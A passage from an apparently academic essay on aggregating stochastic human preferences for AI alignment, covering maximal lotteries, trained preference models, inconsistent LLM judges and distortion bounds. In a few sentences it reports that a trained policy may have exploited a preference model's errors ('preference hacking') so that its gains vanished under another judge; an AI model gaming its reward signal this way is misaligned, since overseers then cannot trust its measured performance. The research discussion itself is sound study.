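Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with the advisor of another student, Bob. Bob's advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices look far more sensible, since they favor A over B and C, and B over C. But P(C≻A) is 0.3, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the condition fails. If the advisor ranked A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%, both rankings would hold on at least 80% of occasions, so A would rank above C at least 80% of the time.

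So the test can accept a cycle and reject choices that have a clear winner. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that, of the two advisors, only Bob's could be irrational. Under the true-and-error model, Bob's advisor could instead always rank the places A, B, C but make mistakes, with a flip rate of 10% on two of the pairs and 30% on the third. But no fixed ranking with flip rates below 1/2 could produce the choices of Jim's advisor.

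If Bob's choices vary because he makes mistakes, his advisor has little reason to treat each occasion as a voter, since a vote for C over A would be a mistake. The maximal lottery still picks A every time, which is the right result if A is the true favourite. But the argument for using it is then that majorities cancel errors, rather than that it is fair to each occasion.

The choices of Tversky's first student break six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles. The breaches are small, however, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.34, so a mixture of consistent rankings could easily have produced them. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of choices violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. The test was reasonably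 powerful, detecting the violation about 77% of the time in data simulated from randomly chosen probabilities that broke the inequalities.

Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, but objects that the test uses only the overall proportions for each pair. He imagines someone who answers all three comparisons in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks, the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the other 34, the person makes the opposite choice on every pair. Every block is cyclic, but the three proportions are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, so the data pass the test. Conversely, Jim's advisor has a consistent ranking each day, but if he asked her the three questions on three days picked at random, she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%.

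Passing the test therefore shows only that some electorate of rankings could produce the choice probabilities. In Birnbaum's example, the person doesn't actually hold those rankings. Even when the person does hold rankings, the choice frequencies may not reveal which ones, because, as Lin stresses, different distributions over preferences can produce identical choices. Suppose someone choosing between any two of the answers a, b and c picks each half the time. They might hold the ranking a, b, c on half of all occasions and c, b, a on the rest, in which case b and c are always neighbours and count as clones. Or they might hold b, a, c on half and c, a, b on the rest, in which case b and c are never neighbours. Both cases give the same table of probabilities, so the table alone is not enough to apply the guarantee about clones to one person's occasions of choice.

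### Do occasions have claims of their own?

Voting theorists have reasons to care about these axioms that do not obviously apply to one person's choices on different occasions. When 51 people outvote 49, the 49 bear a loss, and the majority's gains do nothing for them. If the votes are instead one person's preferences on 100 occasions, the gains and losses fall to the same person, so nobody is treated unfairly. The worry that a planner might change the result by dividing up the electorate is also much weaker when all the voters are the same person on different days.

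A person might mildly prefer a on 51 occasions and strongly prefer b on 49, and would then be better off with b. Ignoring the strength of preferences is easier to defend between people, because strength is hard to compare from one person to another, but a single person can often say which disappointment would be worse. A developer can also sometimes find out which occasion it is. The maximal lottery sends Jim's advisor to the nearest of the three places only a third of the time, whereas asking her where she is teaching would get it right every time. If an annotator's choices vary because of something that could go into the prompt, including it is better than randomizing.

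The reply to this objection is that people may have no lasting interests behind their choices, and may construct a preference only when someone asks them to choose. The objection depends on there being such interests, which a developer could serve better by looking past momentary preferences. Tversky defined preference by probabilities because he thought that the inconsistencies in repeated choices reflected "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process".

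His interviews with the students support this to some extent. One said he had chosen by the prize when two gambles were close together and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences had satisfied it. They seem to have applied a rule to each pair they saw, without consulting a ranking of all five gambles. If that is typical, there may be no "real" preference for a developer to use in place of a person's momentary choices.

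This is a decent argument for aggregating the occasions, but it doesn't show that each should count equally. Someone might reasonably ask a developer to give less weight to choices they made late at night or without reading to the end. People can ask this about their own choices, but voters have no such authority over other people's ballots.

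## The view that a preference probability is a trained model's estimate

Case (E), in which a network supplies the 0.55 for two answers that nobody has compared, is the normal situation in training.

Munos and colleagues built their preference model from a language model, which they gave a text, two summaries, and an instruction to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2. They took a single number from the network's last layer, mapped it to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ, and trained the network to fit 92,820 human comparisons. On test comparisons with high-confidence labels, the output fell on the same side of 1/2 as the human label about 78% of the time at best. Because this accuracy depends only on which summary the model favors, it doesn't show whether an output of 0.55 corresponds to 55% of anything.

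### Training as averaging

The standard training loss is cross-entropy. If the model outputs p for "a beats b", the loss is −log p when the annotator picked a (label 1) and −log(1 − p) when the annotator picked b (label 0). Suppose the same pair comes up many times and a wins a fraction s of them. The average loss is

L(p) = −s·log p − (1 − s)·log(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss is (p − s)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below s and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs s, the average label.

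Suppose person i supplies a fraction w_i of the comparisons and picks a with probability p_i on a random occasion. The average label is then the sum of w_i·p_i over all people. In case (A), 55 of the p_i are 1 and 45 are 0. In cases (B) and (C), they are all 0.55. In case (D), ten are 1 and ninety are 1/2. If everyone contributes equally, the average is 0.55 in all four cases.

If people have settled preferences and report them accurately, this optimum matches the probability Munos and colleagues describe, that a "randomly chosen human" prefers option a. Otherwise, it is the probability that a random person picks option a on a random occasion. Training averages over whatever the model's input leaves out, which usually includes who the annotator was and when they answered.

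### Lukewarm coffee

Reward models, which give each answer a single score, add an assumption to this averaging. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) make it explicit by supposing that an annotator has an "implicit preference distribution" p\* over all possible answers and follows Luce's choice rule, with p\*(x) as the strength of answer x. They prove that the cross-entropy loss is then lowest when e^(r(x)) is proportional to p\*(x), where r(x) is the reward for answer x. On this account, the reward model has estimated one person's random choices. In a simulation, a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons from one annotator recovered both peaks of that annotator's distribution.

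The account fails when there are two annotators with opposite preferences. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee. The dataset does not record who judged which pair, so for many pairs of temperatures their strong preferences average out to a probability near 0.5. A model trained as if there were one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. Similarly, when one simulated annotator favoured short sentences and the other long ones, the trained model produced many of medium length.

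A preference model that takes both answers as input can represent the pooled probabilities, which a single score per answer cannot. But this does not rule out lukewarm coffee. In the simulation, the favourite temperatures are −2.5 and 2.5 on an arbitrary scale, and the hot-coffee drinker has a weight of 3/5. Under the formulas, a temperature of 1 beats 2.5 with probability 0.55, because the iced-coffee drinker almost always picks the cooler cup and the hot-coffee drinker, who is less fussy, picks it about a quarter of the time.

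### Three types of people

The example in which Munos and colleagues mix definite preferences with probabilities of 1/2 shows what the average hides. Call the answers a, b and c. People of type 1 always choose b over a, type 2 always choose a over c, and type 3 always choose c over b. On every other pair, each type has a probability of 1/2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. Averaging gives the probability that the row answer beats the column answer:

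| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1/2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 2/3 + ε/4 |
| **b** | 2/3 − ε/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 − ε/4 |
| **c** | 1/3 − ε/4 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 1/2 |

For small ε this is a cycle in which b beats a, a beats c, and c beats b. The probabilities of 1/2 cancel out of the margins, so each margin equals the share of the one type with a definite preference on that pair. The formula for cycles gives a and b probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and c probability 1/3 − ε, which is the equilibrium Munos and colleagues report. Using a reward model would instead lead to choosing only a when ε is positive and only b when ε is negative.

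They consider the mixed result better aligned with human diversity, since each type has a favourite among the three answers and each answer gets about a third. But the match between types and answers is weaker than this suggests. When type 1 becomes rarer, c is the answer that loses probability, although type 1's definite preference is for b over a.

A probability of 1/2 here could mean indifference resolved by a coin toss. In that case type 1 is indifferent between a and c and between c and b, yet prefers b to a, so no ranking with ties describes these people. It could also mean that each person chooses at random, ranking the answers c, b, a on half of all occasions and b, a, c on the rest. Or type 1 could consist of two equal groups, each of which always holds one of those rankings. All three explanations imply the same table and the same lottery. Neither a network trained on the labels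 nor a developer who saw only its outputs could distinguish them.

### Where the data run out

The discussion so far has treated the averages as exact. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with finite data or an imperfect network, the quality of the estimate depends on how much data there is near the pair being compared. Halpern and colleagues say that a learned model has to generalize to new answers, new prompts and new people.

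The network uses the same weights for every pair, so training on one comparison also changes its output for similar prompts and answers. If annotators usually picked the longer of two answers, the network will tend to favour the longer answer in a pair that nobody has judged. An estimate of 0.55 for that pair may then mean that answers like the first won 55% of the time in similar pairs.

Small samples can also pull estimates toward 0.5. Khalaf and colleagues deliberately do this by adding a smoothing constant of 1 to their vote counts. If each model in a pair gets one extra win, a record of 5 wins in 5 votes becomes 6 in 7, and the margin falls from 1 to 0.71. With 100 wins in 100 votes, it falls only to 0.98. Penalties on large weights can have a similar effect in a network, but a network that trains for too long on a few labels may instead memorize them and give estimates close to 0 or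 1.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. For a model trained on every individual label, the average probability of the majority's choice was only 0.67 on pairs where no annotator had rejected that choice. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it was 0.58. The averages of the labels would be much further apart, so these outputs are poor estimates of shares.

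For pairs unlike any in the training data, the network's output may mostly reflect the language model the developers started with. For example, it may favour whichever answer comes first. Munos and colleagues assume that P(a≻b) and P(b≻a) add up to 1, but this need not hold for a network that reads the answers in order. Averaging the estimates of each probability from both orders makes them add up to 1.

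### Processing choices that change the lottery

In a cycle where a beats b by 0.6, b beats c by 0.2, and c beats a by 0.2, the maximal lottery gives 60% to c and 20% each to a and b. The following table varies only how the developer handles the labels and keeps everyone's preferences fixed.

| Treatment | M(a,b) | M(b,c) | M(c,a) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all labels | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
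| Majority label from panels of three | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 21% | 21% | 57% |
| Majority label from very large panels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First margin shrunk by half | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Pair c, a never compared | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | at least 25% | 0% | at most 75% |

Developers often collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues call this standard practice, and Halpern and colleagues say many prominent deployments do it, treating the rest of the information as noise. A model trained on these labels with cross-entropy then estimates the probability that a panel's majority picks a. As the panels grow, every margin approaches 1 or −1, and the lottery comes to depend only on which option wins each pair, as in Kreweras's version.

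Whether this is a mistake depends on why annotators disagree. In case (C), where everyone prefers a and 45% of reports are errors, a large panel recovers the unanimous preference that the average hides. In case (A), it discards the preferences of 45 people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that "soft" labels, which record the distribution of votes, can preserve valid disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further, arguing that when annotators systematically disagree, their distribution is the correct training target.

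But switching to individual labels may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that even their models trained on all the labels favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not change the lottery, but margins shrink more for pairs with less data. If the developer has few comparisons of a with b and many of the other two pairs, the 0.6 margin between a and b might be estimated as 0.3, which would lower c's probability to 43%. Shrinkage cannot reverse a margin, so a Condorcet winner remains one, but borrowing data from similar pairs can reverse a margin.

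*Missing pairs.* If the developer treats an uncompared pair as a tie, as Khalaf and colleagues do, deleting the comparisons of c with a breaks the cycle. Answer a then beats b and ties with c, so any lottery over a and c that gives a at least 25% is maximal, including the one that always picks a. The maximal lottery is no longer unique, and b's probability falls from 20% to zero.

Developers sometimes do the reverse and turn ties into missing pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes from four datasets into soft labels and discards every pair at exactly 0.5. A network trained on the remaining pairs has to estimate the discarded ones from them, so it may predict a preference where the votes were evenly split. In one of the datasets, the votes come from ten reward models, each voting for the answer it scores higher, so a label of 0.6 means that six of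 the ten models scored that answer higher.

### Votes grouped by language

Khalaf and colleagues do not use a trained network, but their vote counts are pooled estimates as well, because they combine many people, prompts and occasions. Written out as matrices, the margins in their example with English and Spanish speakers are:

| | English: 1 | English: 2 | English: 3 | Spanish: 1 | Spanish: 2 | Spanish: 3 |
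|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Model 2** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Model 3** | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The English speakers' maximal lottery always returns model 1, which wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The Spanish speakers' maximal lottery returns each model with probability 1/3, and wins 30% of the time against model 1 among English speakers. If we allow every mix of the two groups, the robust lottery returns model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40% of the time against any rival in either group. No lottery can guarantee winning at least half the time in both groups, because none is maximal for both.

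For real data, Khalaf and colleagues used about 136,000 votes that visitors to LMArena cast between April and July 2025. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes, 26,172 of them on English prompts. The pair of models with the most disagreement was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Votes on English prompts favoured Opus, while votes on Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts favoured Gemini. They put the probability of a reversal between two randomly drawn groups at 46.7%.

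This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. The pair received 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese, and 2 × (54/86) × (32/86) gives the 46.7% figure. That figure therefore reflects only how many votes fell on each side of the language divide, and it cannot exceed 50%. It is also the highest of 253 pairs. Chance may account for some of the reversals, because if 60% of a group prefer one model, a sample of five voters would show a majority for the other about 32% of the time.

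The entries of the pooled matrix also describe slightly different populations, since the share of English votes ranges from 63% to 70% among the five pairs with the most disagreement. The language groups don't correspond exactly to groups of people, because voters are anonymous and the prompt's language was the only identifier available. Polish and English votes may therefore differ because of what people asked about.

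Khalaf and colleagues computed the robust lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As they allowed for larger shifts in the mix of languages, the win rate rose in the worst-off group and fell modestly in the best-off group. They saw the same pattern on HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' ethnic groups. An ordinary maximal lottery is unbeaten on the votes used to compute it, but on LMArena its win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-out votes, even though they came from the same website. The drop was about 2 points for the most cautious robust lottery.

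In another of their datasets, one model "beats" another on a question if it answers correctly and the other doesn't. The preference probabilities there come from test questions, not from anyone's preferences.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model to make the comparison. Munos and colleagues evaluated their trained policies by counting how often PaLM 2 Large output 1 or 2 over 2,000 samples. Such a model can give different answers for the same pair, so its win rates include randomness that doesn't come from any annotator.

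In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 counts as good.

| Judge | Consistency of summaries | Choosing between chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
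| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

In the first task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In the second, they chose between two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie. Qwen 3, the steadiest judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier had no equivalent data on how often human raters contradict themselves.

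A judge's verdicts can vary much more on some pairs than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. The median was only 4% to 6%, but the rate exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the first answer in 21 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. All these judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

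*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) offers a partial defence. Inconsistent verdicts tend to occur when the two answers are close in quality, and those comparisons often matter least for recovering a ranking. This is less reassuring for a maximal lottery, because getting the sign of a small margin wrong can create or destroy a Condorcet winner.

Turning off random sampling does not solve the problem. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that doing so slightly lowered the judges' accuracy on the summaries, from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen 3, whereas a majority vote over three random runs raised it to 80.6%. A judge can also give the same answer every time and be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures self-consistency separately from agreement with human ratings.

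Sampling settings also affect the margins. Suppose a judge's verdict is a single token, with probability 0.55 for a. Without sampling, the judge returns a every time, and the margin rises from 0.1 to 1, as it does with majority labels from a very large panel. Intermediate settings of the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, distort margins less. At half the normal temperature, the cycle with margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would give c 53% instead of 60%, even though the temperature has nothing to do with anyone's opinion.

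### What carries over from the model to people

The best argument for using a model's estimates is that there is no alternative for pairs of answers nobody has compared. Leaving those pairs blank amounts to assuming a tie, which is usually a worse guess. Munos and colleagues add that a preference model should depend less than a reward model on which answers were in the training data, because it compares two answers directly instead of scoring each against an implicit set of other answers.

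If the model is calibrated, its outputs also match the population on average. Calibration means that among pairs for which it outputs 0.55, the first answer wins about 55% of new comparisons. But suppose the true probability is 0.7 for half of these pairs and 0.4 for the other half. The model is still calibrated, yet it predicts the wrong winner for the second half, and computing a maximal lottery requires each margin to be about right.

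When the model's estimates are wrong, the main guarantee still holds in a weaker form. Suppose every margin in the model's matrix is within δ of the true one. The lottery's expected margin against any rival is at least zero in the model's matrix, and using the true margins instead lowers it by at most δ. So the lottery wins at least 1/2 − δ/2 of the time against any rival among real people. With margin errors of up to 0.1, that is 45%. Khalaf and colleagues use the same inequality in their proofs. The bound holds even if the errors change the lottery completely, for instance by turning a narrow winner into a narrow loser.

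A maximal lottery is defined against every possible answer, and a language model can write an enormous number of them. Training searches for the answers that the preference model rates highly, which include some that it overrates. In the experiments by Munos and colleagues, a policy trained by playing against itself beat the standard method's policy 74% of the time according to the preference model used in training. That advantage disappeared when PaLM 2 Large was the judge, with the policy winning 49% of the time. The comparison isn't clean, because the first figure includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the second judge is also a language model.

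Munos and colleagues suspect that a different policy, trained only to beat the starting model, exploited the preference model's errors ("preference hacking"). With PaLM 2 Large as the judge, it beat the starting model 94% of the time, the lowest rate of any trained policy. But it also had the lowest score under the preference model used in training, so it may simply have trained badly.

The axioms carry over to a model's estimates less well than the win rate does, because they constrain how the rule responds to a matrix, whether or not the matrix reflects people's preferences. If everybody would prefer a to b but the model outputs 0.45 for that pair, the lottery can return b every time and still satisfy efficiency with respect to the matrix. The network may give quite different outputs for a paraphrase that readers would treat as a clone, and then clone consistency doesn't apply to it. Population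 consistency holds if a developer averages the outputs of two countries' preference models, but it may fail if the developer trains a single network on both countries' comparisons, because that network will make its own errors.

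## Whether the social-choice guarantees survive when individuals choose at random

The same margins give the same maximal lottery whatever they measure. But some guarantees that hold when people have settled preferences fail when people choose at random, even if the developer knows every probability exactly.

### Votes weighted by consistency

Let p_i(a≻b) be the probability that person i picks a when offered a and b. If everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, the pooled margin is

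M(a,b) = average over people of [2p_i(a≻b) − 1].

The term in brackets is the person's own margin, which acts as a vote of variable size. Someone who always picks a contributes 1, someone who picks a 60% of the time contributes 0.2, and someone who tosses a coin contributes nothing. A person with a settled preference and a flip rate of e casts a vote of size 1 − 2e for the answer they prefer. The overall margin therefore weights people by how consistently they choose, whereas on the share reading every vote has size 1.

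If each person follows the logistic model, this becomes

M(a,b) = average over people of tanh(β(u_i(a) − u_i(b))/2),

because 2σ(x) − 1 equals tanh(x/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out at 1 and −1. How much a strong preference counts relative to a weak one therefore depends on β:

| β | Vote for a utility gap of 0.1 | Vote for a utility gap of 1 | Weak votes needed to balance a strong one |
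|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

For very large β, every vote has size 1 and the maximal lottery is the one that settled preferences would give. For very small β, the margin is approximately β/2 times the difference in average utility between the two answers. Such margins cannot form a cycle, so the lottery returns the answer with the highest average utility, however few people prefer it. For intermediate β, the rule is a compromise between majority rule and maximizing average utility, set by how noisy the annotators are rather than by the developer.

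Suppose 60% of people prefer a, with a flip rate of 0.40, and 40% prefer b, with a flip rate of 0.05. The first group picks a 60% of the time and the second picks it 5% of the time, so

P(a≻b) = 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38.

On average, each member of the majority adds 0.2 to a's margin over b, and each member of the minority subtracts 0.9. The resulting margin is −0.24, so the maximal lottery always returns b, although a clear majority prefers a. At these flip rates, a would need the support of more than 82% of people to win.

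Whether this is a defect depends on why the majority is inconsistent. If everyone follows the logistic model with the same β, choice rates of 60% and 95% imply that the minority's utility gap is about seven times the majority's. Answer b then has the higher average utility, which is a reasonable argument for returning it. But the majority may care just as much and have chosen less consistently because they were reading in a second language or on a phone. In that case, the same choice rates would lead the rule to give less weight to the preferences of people who found the task harder.

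A weighted vote also rewards people for exaggerating. If the 60% agreed to click on a every time, P(a≻b) would rise from 0.38 to 0.62 and a would win, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that remove this incentive. They too assume that each person chooses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model. In one family of rules, people vote separately on each decision the system will face, and only the direction of each vote counts, so nobody gains by overstating a preference. To do this with comparison data, a developer would need to know which answer each annotator usually picks, and a single label from each annotator is weak evidence of that.

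### Population consistency

Most of the axioms constrain how a rule's outputs relate to one another, so they depend little on where the margins come from. Brandl and colleagues point out that only one of their conditions, which concerns a single voter and two options, interprets the voters' preferences.

Population consistency still holds when people choose at random, because its proof requires only that the pooled matrix be a weighted average of the groups' matrices, and it still is. The proof works even if each group is a single person.

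Random choice can change how much each group counts. Suppose everyone in one country has an extra 0.25 chance of reporting the opposite of what they would otherwise report. All the margins in that country halve, which leaves its own maximal lottery unchanged. But after pooling, 100 people from that country have the same influence as 50 people from a country without the extra noise. Population consistency does not prevent this, since it applies only when the groups already agree on a lottery.

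The theorem that no other rule satisfies the axioms is harder to apply to people who choose at random. It requires the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and random choices provide those fractions only if each occasion on which a person chooses can be treated as a voter with a consistent ranking. Otherwise, a maximal lottery still has the properties just described, but the theorem doesn't show that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

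### Clones that are harder to read

When preferences are settled, two answers that everyone ranks next to each other have the same margins against every other answer, but this has to be assumed when people choose at random. If a and its paraphrase a′ have the same choice probabilities against every other answer, the guarantee about clones holds. The proof starts with a maximal lottery from before the paraphrase was added and divides a's probability between the two versions according to a maximal lottery on just those two. The new lottery has the same expected margin as the old one against any other answer. Against either version, its expected margin is the old lottery's expected margin against a plus a nonnegative amount from the comparison between the versions. None of these margins is negative, so the new lottery is maximal.

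People who like two versions of an answer equally well may still choose them at different rates, because one may be harder to read. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, all by 0.2. The maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of 1/3. Now add a′, a paraphrase of a that everyone considers exactly as good as a when compared with b and c, but that is so convoluted that it beats b and loses to c by only 0.1. If a′ narrowly beats a, the lottery drops a and gives a′ a probability of 1/2, leaving b and c with 1/4 each.

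The paraphrase gains probability because it confuses people. Under the formula for cycles, noise in the comparisons with a′ lowers the weights of b and c, but the weight of a′ depends on the margin between b and c, which people still compare as reliably as before. If a narrowly beats a′ instead, a keeps its probability of 1/3 and a′ gets probability 0.

### Condorcet winners of encounters

Suppose each comparison between two answers is made by a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen occasion. A maximal lottery still gives all the probability to an answer that wins more than half of its comparisons with every other answer, so Condorcet consistency holds for comparisons. It does not hold for people. In the 60/40 example, most people prefer a, but a receives no probability because b wins 62% of the comparisons.

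The main guarantee changes in the same way. The lottery still wins at least half of its encounters with any rival, but this win rate does not measure how many people prefer its answer. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a, with a flip rate of 0.499, and one prefers b, with a flip rate of 0.01. On average, each of the 99 adds a net 0.002 votes for a, about 0.2 in total, while the one person adds 0.98 for b. So the lottery returns b, although 99% of people prefer a. This could not happen if everyone had the same flip rate on the pair, because the noise would shrink all the votes equally and the majority would keep its lead.

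### Efficiency under strong and weak transitivity

Efficiency requires that b get no probability if everybody prefers a to b. Applied literally to individual choices, this condition rules out very little, because it covers only the case in which nobody ever picks b over a. A more useful version when people choose at random would be that b gets no probability if every person picks a over b more than half the time. Whether a maximal lottery satisfies this version depends on how consistent each person's choices are.

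The social-choice guarantees survive if everyone satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which sets a minimum for how often a person picks the best of three answers over the worst. The proof shows that someone who usually picks a over b also picks a over any third answer c at least as often as they pick b over c.

- The person picks b over c at least half the time. Strong transitivity, applied to a, b and c in that order, gives P(a≻c) ≥ P(b≻c) directly.
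- The person usually picks c over b, but picks a over c at least half the time. Then P(a≻c) is at least 1/2 and P(b≻c) is below 1/2.
- The person usually picks c over both. Strong transitivity, applied to c, a and b in that order, gives P(c≻b) ≥ P(c≻a), which is the same inequality seen from the other side.

After averaging over people, a beats b, and a's margin against any third answer is at least as large as b's. A lottery that sometimes returned b would therefore lose to the same lottery with a in place of b, just as with settled preferences. The logistic model satisfies strong transitivity, so this version of efficiency holds for any population of logistic choosers, even if β differs from person to person.

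Weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that a person's more frequent choices form a consistent order, is not enough. Consider two people whose probabilities are as follows:

| | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Person 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Pooled | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.695 |
| Pooled margin | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Person 1's more frequent choices rank the answers a, b, c, and person 2's rank them c, a, b. The pooled margins form a cycle, and the formula for cycles assigns probabilities of about 54% to a, 44% to b and 2% to c. So b receives nearly half the probability even though both people choose a over b more often than not.

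Both people's choices are plausible. Person 1 has trouble comparing a with anything, and person 2 has trouble comparing b with anything. He and Natenzon's model, in which the distances between options vary, can produce this kind of pattern. For each person, the three probabilities in the table add up to between 1 and 2, so each could be drawing a consistent ranking at random on every occasion. If each occasion counts as a voter, no axiom fails, because 49% of the voters prefer b to a. An axiom fails only if the developer cares about what each person usually prefers.

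It can also be much worse than 44%. Suppose one person in ten is like person 1 and the other nine are like person 2, except that 99% of the time these nine pick c over a. Then a beats b by 0.02, b beats c by 0.08, and c beats a by 0.88. The lottery returns b about 90% of the time, although nine people in ten rank it last. Most people can hardly tell b from c, so the few who can tell decide which of the two wins. Because c beats a by a wide margin and only b beats c, the lottery gives b most of the weight.

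### The reply from average utility

Random choice weakens the guarantees discussed so far, but inconsistent choices can carry information that consistent ones don't. Someone who picks a over b every time might care a great deal or hardly at all. If people waver more when they care less, how often they pick a over b is evidence of how strong their preference is, and a rule that gives wavering votes less weight could make people better off on average.

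Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and these utilities can differ between users in any way. Users choose according to the logistic model, with the same β for everyone. The developer wants high average utility but sees only the pooled comparisons. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any answer could achieve to the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

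When each person always chooses the option they prefer, no Condorcet-consistent rule has finite distortion. If 51 people in 100 get a utility of 0.01 from a and nothing from b, while the other 49 get 1 from b and nothing from a, such a rule picks a. The average utility is then 0.0051, compared with 0.49 for b. The ratio between these averages grows without limit as the majority's utility from a approaches zero.

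For logistic choosers, the maximal lottery has a distortion of exactly

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

in the limit of unlimited comparisons. The number of answers does not appear in the formula.

| β | How often a user picks an answer of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
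| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Gölz and colleagues suggest it is plausible that a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 4.60 and a distortion of about 2.34. The guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently and disappears for very large β, which fits the example with settled choices.

### Why the bound holds

The proof rests on an inequality for a single user. If the user's utilities for x and y are u and v, then

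tanh(β(u − v)/2) ≤ (β/2)·u − tanh(β/2)·v.

The left side is the user's margin for x over y. The right side is linear in the two utilities, so averaging it over users gives the same expression in their average utilities. The inequality holds because, for utility gaps between 0 and 1, the tanh curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/2, and above the chord joining its endpoints, which has slope tanh(β/2). The tangent limits how much x can win by when u is larger than v, and the chord gives the least x can lose by when v is larger.

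Now let x be an answer drawn from the maximal lottery and y the answer with the highest average utility. The lottery's expected margin against any answer is at least zero. Averaging the inequality over users and draws gives

0 ≤ (β/2) × (the lottery's average utility) − tanh(β/2) × (the best average utility).

Rearranging this shows that the best average utility is at most (β/2)/tanh(β/2) times the lottery's, which is the same factor as before, written differently. The proof uses only one property of maximal lotteries, that no rival beats them on average. When individuals choose at random, this property still limits how much average utility people can lose, though it no longer implies that half of them prefer the result.

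Unusually, the theorem of Gölz and colleagues assumes nothing about how one user's answers relate to each other. A user who sees the same pair twice may be certain to give the same answer both times. Suppose 1,000 users have identical utilities and the logistic formula gives 0.55 for a over b. The theorem covers a population in which each user picks a on 55% of occasions, and also one in which 550 always pick a and 450 always pick b. It requires only that choice rates among people with the same utilities follow the logistic curve, whether or not any individual is inconsistent.

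This generality depends on what utility means. In the second population, 450 people always pick b although their utility for a is higher, so utility cannot be whatever their settled choices reveal. It has to be something like how good the answer would be for them, which they can be persistently wrong about. Someone who thinks that settled choices define what is good for a person will reject that description and return to the example of the 51 and the 49.

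### Can another rule do better?

Pooled comparisons do not always contain enough information to find the best answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless choice probabilities are a linear function of utility gaps, two populations can produce identical probabilities but differ in which answer has the higher average utility.

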